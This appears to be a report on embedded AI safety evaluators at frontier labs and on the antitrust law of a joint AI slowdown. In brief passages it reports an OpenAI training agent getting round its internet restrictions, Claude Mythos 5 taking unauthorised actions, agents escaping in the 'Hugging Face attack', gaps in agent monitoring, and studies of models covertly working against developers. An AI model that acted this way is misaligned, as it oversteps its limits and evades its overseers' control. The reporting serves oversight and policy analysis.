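- **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

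Private interviews are important because staff often know which document matters or which problem nobody wrote down, and they are less likely to mention it with a manager in the room.

Even full access would not guarantee that an evaluation changes anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may "not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. Apollo is itself an evaluator, and OpenAI later let Apollo inside the company.

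### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to what the letter asks for. Six METR employees have the laptops, office space and internal access that Amodei described in September. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

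METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This gives Anthropic some reason not to abuse redactions, because readers could learn that METR objected.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Excluding architecture is more difficult to defend because some design changes could make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, which would matter for safety. A team with this much access would probably notice the effect without seeing the design, but it might not be able to explain it.

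METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a system that Anthropic is still building. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

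Anthropic has good reason to start with limited trust in an organisation it has not worked with much. But a report that needs the company's approval is weak evidence even when favourable, because the public can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September. Its work will include evaluating models and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). At the time of the announcement, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

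### OpenAI's arrangements and Altman's promise

OpenAI tried a version of embedding evaluators before Altman promised it. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, according to Reuters.

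The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers were not free to disclose on their own whether it had done so. The pilot shows that two outsiders with real access can find problems in three weeks that the company had missed, but readers of the summary cannot check much of what they are told, including whether the repairs worked.

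On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the organisations can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with the researchers responsible.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will check four claims:

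1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make the models safer.

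These are useful questions, and OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone investigate them. A narrow scope can be an advantage, because an evaluator who tests one specific claim may reach a clearer answer than one who spends months examining a company without a specific focus. Apollo itself had recommended building evaluations around developers' safety claims.

Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that they may hold substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and that they cannot read its Slack messages. Her criticism appears in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that the industry has no established standards for embedding. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's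 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

The choice of questions is a bigger shortfall. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check would make an agreement to slow down verifiable. An evaluator who knows everything about one training run still can't tell whether the company kept its promises about the others.

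OpenAI has therefore not yet kept Altman's promise. It links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary statement from September. The Accord includes a request for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how the work should be done, so the agreements probably satisfy it. The agreements cover only a first phase. OpenAI says it wants longer engagements and expects to deepen these relationships over time.

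OpenAI's dispute with former employees makes the restrictions on conversation more worrying. In October it dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, staff who have watched the dispute may be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

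The table sets out the terms. A dash means that these accounts give no details.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on access | Right to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (Reuters) | Six people | Systems and staff, much like the company's risk assessment teams | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto. Narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | METR |
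| SecureBio at Anthropic (Reuters) | — | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow question only | Needs Anthropic's approval | — |
| Faculty at Anthropic (Reuters) | Five-year investment plan | Model evaluation and red-teaming, with details unsettled in September | — | Unsettled in September | Anthropic funds the work directly |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, pilot (Reuters) | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Escorts on site. Company devices only | Broad summary, with redactions the researchers could not disclose on their own | METR takes no payment for risk assessment. Redwood — |
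| Apollo at OpenAI (thezvi) | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI selects the staff and can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Two reports. Redactions for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — |
| METR at OpenAI (thezvi) | — | Checkpoints and records from the largest reinforcement learning run | That run only. A wider monitoring study awaits agreement | — | METR takes no payment for risk assessment |
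| Transluce at OpenAI (thezvi) | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Approved models, documents and researchers only | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI (ITPro) | — | The inner workings of models during training | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | — |

Apollo's agreement also shows how a company can limit what evaluators publish without having a veto. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep office rumours out of Apollo's reports, but gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that is hardest to get from documents.

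### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, but by early December there was no clear sign that any of them had given outsiders employee-like access. All three have worked with the outside evaluator METR in other ways. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in pilot risk assessments with METR, and xAI has given it access to models.

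Google has put more effort into two alternatives. One is the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July, which would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing an organisation that would test advanced models before release.

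The other is a way to test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, wanted to test Google's Gemini without letting Google see the questions, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. Google did not want to hand over the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how they solved this. The encrypted questions and the weights went into a secure computing environment at Google. The hardware let both sides confirm that it would run only the code they had approved, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

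This removes one of the usual excuses for refusing an outside test. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, so the public still has no safety score. Like tests of open-weight models, the method also reveals nothing about models that Google keeps for itself.

### What the evaluators have published

METR's permanent team at Anthropic had published no report by 23 November, judging by METR's list of publications. The list includes two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but METR does not describe either as the work of the embedded team. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the study of how fast the company was developing AI had begun well before the embedding programme and was separate from it.

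The closest thing to a published embedded evaluation is therefore the summary of the July pilot at OpenAI. It is too early to blame anyone for the lack of others. The permanent team had been announced for less than six weeks, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI would run until about the middle of March 2027 if they began when OpenAI announced the agreement. The rights that seem strongest as written, above all METR's right to dispute a redaction at Anthropic, have not yet been tested on a finding that the company would strongly prefer to hide.

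### Trade secrets and control over publication

AI companies fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. METR works with several competing companies, so its staff could learn a training method at one and accidentally reveal it at another. Companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

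An organisation that holds confidential information from several frontier developers is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) says it protects this information by controlling which devices can connect to its systems and by letting researchers see only the transcripts they are authorised to see. It has also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

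These reasons justify care about who gets in and how they store what they learn more than they justify control over the conclusions. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said something similar. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking for approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

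Verification is harder when the evidence is also a trade secret. METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, had this problem throughout. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind them. The public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, according to the statement on redactions in METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report.

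McCandlish defends the redactions partly on safety grounds, because an explanation of what was speeding Anthropic up could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is serious for a plan that aims to slow everyone down. But it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors, and readers of a redacted report can't judge how much each reason influenced the redactions.

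The embedded team at Anthropic has better terms, since the company can redact only narrow categories. Architecture is one, but a method that makes training more efficient may have nothing to do with architecture. If the team wants to describe such a method, Anthropic will have to allow it or stretch the category to cover it. One solution would be to let a second group, such as another evaluator, the company's board or a government agency, read everything and say whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion. This could be done without helping rivals. Direct access to the board, which the September letter asks for, would partly achieve this.

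Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood say OpenAI's feedback on their Hugging Face report led them to change its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but that they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. To their credit, they also disclose that they made some decisions about what to write partly because they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Any evaluator who needs an invitation has the same incentive, even with a right to publish.

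### What six people can check

Global Security Mag quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents the company produces, and to miss things in the areas they never reach. But John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement with METR the best news he had seen all week.

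Krell's objection is more serious for isolated violations than for routine ones. Suppose evaluators can examine 5% of the relevant records, choose them at random, and recognise a broken rule whenever they see one. If *k* records contain evidence of a violation, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*. This is about 95% for 60 such records, 64% for 20, and 5% for one. So a small team could probably discover that staff were routinely using a new model during a waiting period, but would probably miss a single serious incident.

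These numbers would be much worse if the company chose the records, because it could leave out the ones that mattered. OpenAI's control over which employees evaluators meet may therefore be a greater weakness than the size of the teams. A company that cannot predict where evaluators will look also has more reason to follow the rules in all its work.

Evaluators can use AI to read more. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but evaluators would then be relying on AI systems to report honestly on other AI systems, perhaps ones from the same company. That is uncomfortable if such systems might deceive people.

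More evaluators would also help, but few people have the skills. A ban on working for two developers at once would leave fewer evaluators for each developer. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still lack a viable business model.

### Money and ties

Of these arrangements, the one with Faculty involves the most money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The companies described this as an investment by both, though some critics have misreported it as a $1 billion fee from Anthropic to Accenture.

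Anthropic says it will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly for now because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The September letter does not forbid a developer to pay an evaluator, as long as payment doesn't depend on the findings, but it says the evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. A partnership of this size would break that condition if any large part of it went beyond evaluation. Even without other business, Accenture would have a lot to lose by upsetting Anthropic.

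Goodfire is a similar case at OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi reasonably says the arrangement looks more like contract work than oversight.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it pays for its own work at Anthropic. It accepts free model access and usage, which it needs for its research. Critics including David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

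METR and Sacks may both be right, because METR's statement covers money from companies and executives, while Sacks is complaining about a social and financial circle, which could include an investor who donates or an employee who used to be a colleague. Such ties are common in a field this small and don't prove that anyone has softened a finding. METR could answer more of the complaint by listing which of its donors and staff have a financial stake in a frontier developer. Under the September letter, evaluators are already expected to disclose conflicts of interest.

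METR's record also offers some evidence that it acted independently of Anthropic. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast the company was accelerating. METR's main finding is weaker evidence of independence, because rapid progress supports Amodei's argument for pacing and may also have appealed to potential investors.

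An evaluator that takes no money from the company still depends on it for access. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators to admit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". Pooled funding would not change this unless someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

### The comparison with bank examiners

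Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The two roles are similar day to day, since both involve working among the staff, seeing confidential records and learning how the institution behaves between formal inspections.

But Karpf is right that an invited evaluator lacks the government's power to punish. In the United States, the law entitles bank examiners to see a bank's records, and the agencies that employ them can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners for reaching conclusions it dislikes. Krell adds that examiners at large banks work in teams, rotate and follow procedures established over decades.

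Bank supervision also differs in its funding and secrecy. National banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, so no bank can cut off its examiner's income. Examiners mostly keep their reports confidential, because the main reader is an agency that can act on them. METR has to persuade the public, so redactions weaken its reports more. An evaluator that reported to a regulator with legal powers could leave much more out of its public reports.

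Even with legal powers, evaluators may not get problems fixed. American supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023 but did not make the bank correct them in time.

A dispute in November showed the practical effect of lacking such powers. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. After METR published its study, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded in the system card that the threshold had not been met. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could not have reached that conclusion with confidence after METR's report.

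The disagreement is less clear-cut than it sounds. METR's estimate was for a later model than the one Anthropic was releasing, although thezvi thinks the two are close in ability, and people can reasonably differ over what counts as dramatic. At the end of the month, Anthropic also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, perhaps partly because of METR's findings. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided that it had not crossed it and chose its own response. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency could have used the evaluators' evidence to make that decision itself.

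## Whether competing developers can lawfully slow down together

American antitrust law lets any AI developer slow down by itself for as long as it likes. Competitors risk violating it if they agree to slow down together, as Amodei proposes in the second step of his plan. Some of the cooperation he wants, such as warning one another about dangerous incidents, is probably already lawful. But a court is most likely to strike down the agreements that would slow AI the most.

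### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking what effect they had or why the companies made them. Price fixing, bid rigging and bare agreements to restrict output belong in this group, and executives who make them can go to prison. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Holland & Knight think the legality of a pacing agreement would depend on this classification, because a safety argument is unlikely to save one that a court sees as a bare restriction of output.

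Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. It held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only how an agreement affects competition. Congress had already chosen competition, for dangerous products as well as safe ones, so an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for it.

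Amodei's argument is close to the engineers'. He says competition pushes companies to build dangerous systems too fast, and he wants them to compete less on speed. The 1978 decision does leave room for a different defence, that an agreement makes the market work better. If customers cannot judge for themselves whether a model is safe, a common test might help them choose between models. But a lower risk of catastrophe does not in itself count as a benefit to competition.

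### Three agreements, from safe to risky

Suppose three developers that sell most of the world's frontier AI want to respond together to an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

The developers might start with their safest option, sharing incident reports that explain how the agents escaped, what warning signs staff missed and which repairs worked. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful template for sharing information about AI incidents and model vulnerabilities. The developers would still have to leave out prices, costs and release plans. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team was monitoring information-sharing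 between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Next, the three might adopt a common test that each runs before releasing a model. If they agree only to run it and publish the scores, customers get more information and each company still decides what to release. The legal risk rises if they promise not to release a model that fails, because they would be agreeing to keep products off the market. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, because common standards often help customers, but it would look closely at who chose the pass mark. aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. A similar problem arose in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), where the Supreme Court let stand a verdict against makers of steel electrical conduit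 who had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code.

Finally, developers might cap the growth of training compute, for example by each promising to no more than double the size of its largest training run every year. The only change for customers would be slower progress. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule, and the cap is plainly the first kind. A partial precedent is the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduce air pollution, which they settled without admitting the conspiracy. A compute cap would delay a possibly dangerous technology rather than a safety technology, but *Professional Engineers* leaves a court little room to consider that difference.

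The developers could argue that compute is an input, not an output, and that a court should study such a new kind of agreement before condemning it. The court might agree and apply the rule of reason. The developers would then need to show a benefit to competition to weigh against the harm, and it is hard to see what that would be. OpenAI's November proposal for agreed capability thresholds falls between the common test and the cap, and the longer a threshold delays the developers, the more it resembles the cap.

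### The subscribers' lawsuit

A court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's view that no exemption was needed as evidence that they meant to go ahead anyway.

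Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety but call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* also quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is roughly what the Supreme Court ruled in the engineers' case.

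The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove that the companies agreed to anything. Musk did not commit to any particular conduct by saying "Dario is right", and Altman promised to admit evaluators, which does not restrict output. Companies that slow down because they share a worry have not necessarily conspired. Anthropic and Google also kept releasing models that autumn, so the plaintiffs, who are subscribers, may struggle to show what they lost. Their strongest evidence is probably a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Il Foglio also mentions a report, from the day before the companies' exchange, that leading laboratories were discussing an informal agreement to stagger their releases. If that happened, it would be much riskier legally than talking about safety.

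No ruling seems to have followed by early December. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company may have to hand over years of internal messages before it wins, and it pays three times the damage if it loses.

### Ways to protect an agreement

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the debate over an antitrust waiver. He is probably right about safety work, but each available protection gets weaker as an agreement gets closer to a slowdown.

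The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and has since widened, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government promptly, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. A shared laboratory for alignment research would fit the Act well. The Act also protects organisations that develop standards, though not the companies that take part in them. But its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the venture, as a compute cap does.

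A business review letter is more flexible. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, and that none had asked. He also said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement on cyber threats to cover AI.

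Such a letter does not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, although Mondaq notes that a court may find the government's view persuasive. The department can also change its position. And if *Professional Engineers* prevents courts from trading competition for safety, officials probably cannot do so either. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) makes this argument and adds that an agency that accepted safety as an excuse would soon be asked to accept other worthy causes.

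Companies have less general guidance than they used to. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, asked for public comment on a replacement in February 2026, and had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". New guidelines would help with incident reports and common tests, where companies mostly need reassurance.

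The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection without a new law. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. As safeguards, the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and officials supervise the meetings.

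Governments have mostly used these agreements to increase the supply of something, so using one for a slowdown would be unusual, and someone would probably challenge it. The larger obstacle is that the president would have to act on a danger he has called a hoax, though a different president could use the same law quickly.

Congress could also grant a waiver. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. A vote to open debate on the Senate's version of the bill failed in July, and debate had still not begun in early November (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses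 Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to lapse on 11 December unless Congress extended it.

Even if it passes, the Banks–Schiff proposal would cover only the kind of cooperation that was already legally safest. Amodei's own request, for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", may also be too narrow for his plan, since it would protect the conversations but not a cap agreed in them. By October, AI companies had apparently asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

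Regulation that binds every developer avoids the antitrust problem. If an agency orders all of them to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, a company that obeys has not conspired with anyone. The companies may also lobby together for such a limit, even though they could not lawfully agree on it in private. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint campaigns for legislation, in a case about railways that wanted laws to hold back the trucking industry. But Congress may take years to impose a limit.

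### The same agreement in Europe

European competition law would probably treat the three agreements in the same order. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.)

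An agreement can be exempt from the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves enough competition. Incident reports and an open test could meet these conditions. The developers would have a harder time persuading the Commission that an agreement to slow down promotes progress. An American waiver would not bind the Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover over an agreement that affects the European market.

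### Suspicion of the waiver

Ferguson said on 15 September, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden and rarely agrees with Ferguson, also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, said the law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety, so companies don't need an exemption for it.

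Smaller companies such as Cohere objected to who would write the rules. According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The Democrats who take over Congress in January may be no more willing to grant one, since their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies (Lau et al.).

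Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's collection also opposed an exemption and preferred guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one was open to an exemption, arguing that any explicit coordination without one would be a slippery slope.

Kanter and Lehane mean that companies need no waiver for work on safety and security. Neither said that competitors may agree to build less capable models, so their confidence in existing law doesn't support such an agreement.

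### The cartel argument

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest case that pacing would serve the companies that propose it. Its two economic arguments are easy to confuse because Anthropic benefits in both.

One complaint, which Il Foglio also made, is that regulation would raise rivals' costs. If evaluators, audits and secure facilities cost each developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules could begin to apply, and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

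The other argument is that pacing would free the leading companies from an expensive race. They spend enormous sums on training because a company that stops will fall behind. If they all slowed together, each could spend less without losing its place, and customers would wait longer for better models. An ordinary cartel works the same way, except that these companies would limit capability rather than the output of a product such as steel or oil.

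The magazine finds a precedent in the National Recovery Administration, under which American industries wrote their own codes of competition, exempt from antitrust law, from 1933 until the Supreme Court ended the scheme in 1935. It also compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for, which made it easy to spot cartel members' secret discounts. The comparison is partly right, which is uncomfortable for Amodei. Cartels tend to collapse when members can cheat unseen, and evaluators who can confirm that nobody has exceeded a compute limit would solve that problem for a cartel just as well as for a safety agreement.

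A supporter of pacing can reply that the strength of these objections depends on how a plan is designed. Small developers lose less if compliance costs rise with revenue or a public fund pays for the evaluators. Evaluators can report to a regulator and the public without passing one company's plans to another. A cap on compute would save the leading companies a great deal of money, while Amodei's waiting period would save them very little because they could keep training models throughout. The cartel argument is therefore much stronger against the cap, which Amodei had dropped from his preferred methods by November.

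Who sets the limit on the pace of development matters most. If the companies set it among themselves, outsiders have no way to tell whether it’s there for safety or to protect profits, and the companies may not be able to tell either. Shareholdings make this worse. Alphabet, for example, competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. If an agency sets the limit, gives its reasons in public and can be sued, the companies have less chance to shape the limit for their own profit. They can still lobby the agency, so some suspicion will remain. But many rules that would benefit Anthropic are also good ideas, and the argument that a joint slowdown is a cartel does not by itself show that AI is safe enough to develop without a limit.

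### Slowing down alone

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work without agreeing to do so, which the Sherman Act allows. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in new safeguards. OpenAI does not seem to have announced when it resumed.

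Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own around the start of September. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

Those pauses came after something had gone wrong, but Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's next delay, so it is a better test of whether a company will slow down in advance. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it wanted the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others,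 including some senior technical leaders. It was also building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know that the delay happened, since they never saw Anthropic's original schedule. The best evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there would expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so some delay probably did happen. METR's team inside the company could check the dates, if Anthropic let it publish them.

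Anthropic did not noticeably slow its product releases. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week that OpenAI was stopping its training, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google also released its four Gemini 4 models that autumn. These releases are weaker evidence than they seem that rivals ignored the pauses, because most of a model's training is usually finished some time before its release. A rival that wanted to follow Anthropic's example would have to postpone a training run, and none seems to have announced doing so in the days after Amodei's November essay.

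The delay is at least unconditional. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. A conditional offer would give rivals more reason to join, but an unconditional delay is legally safer, because a company that publicly accepts a conditional offer has come close to making an agreement.

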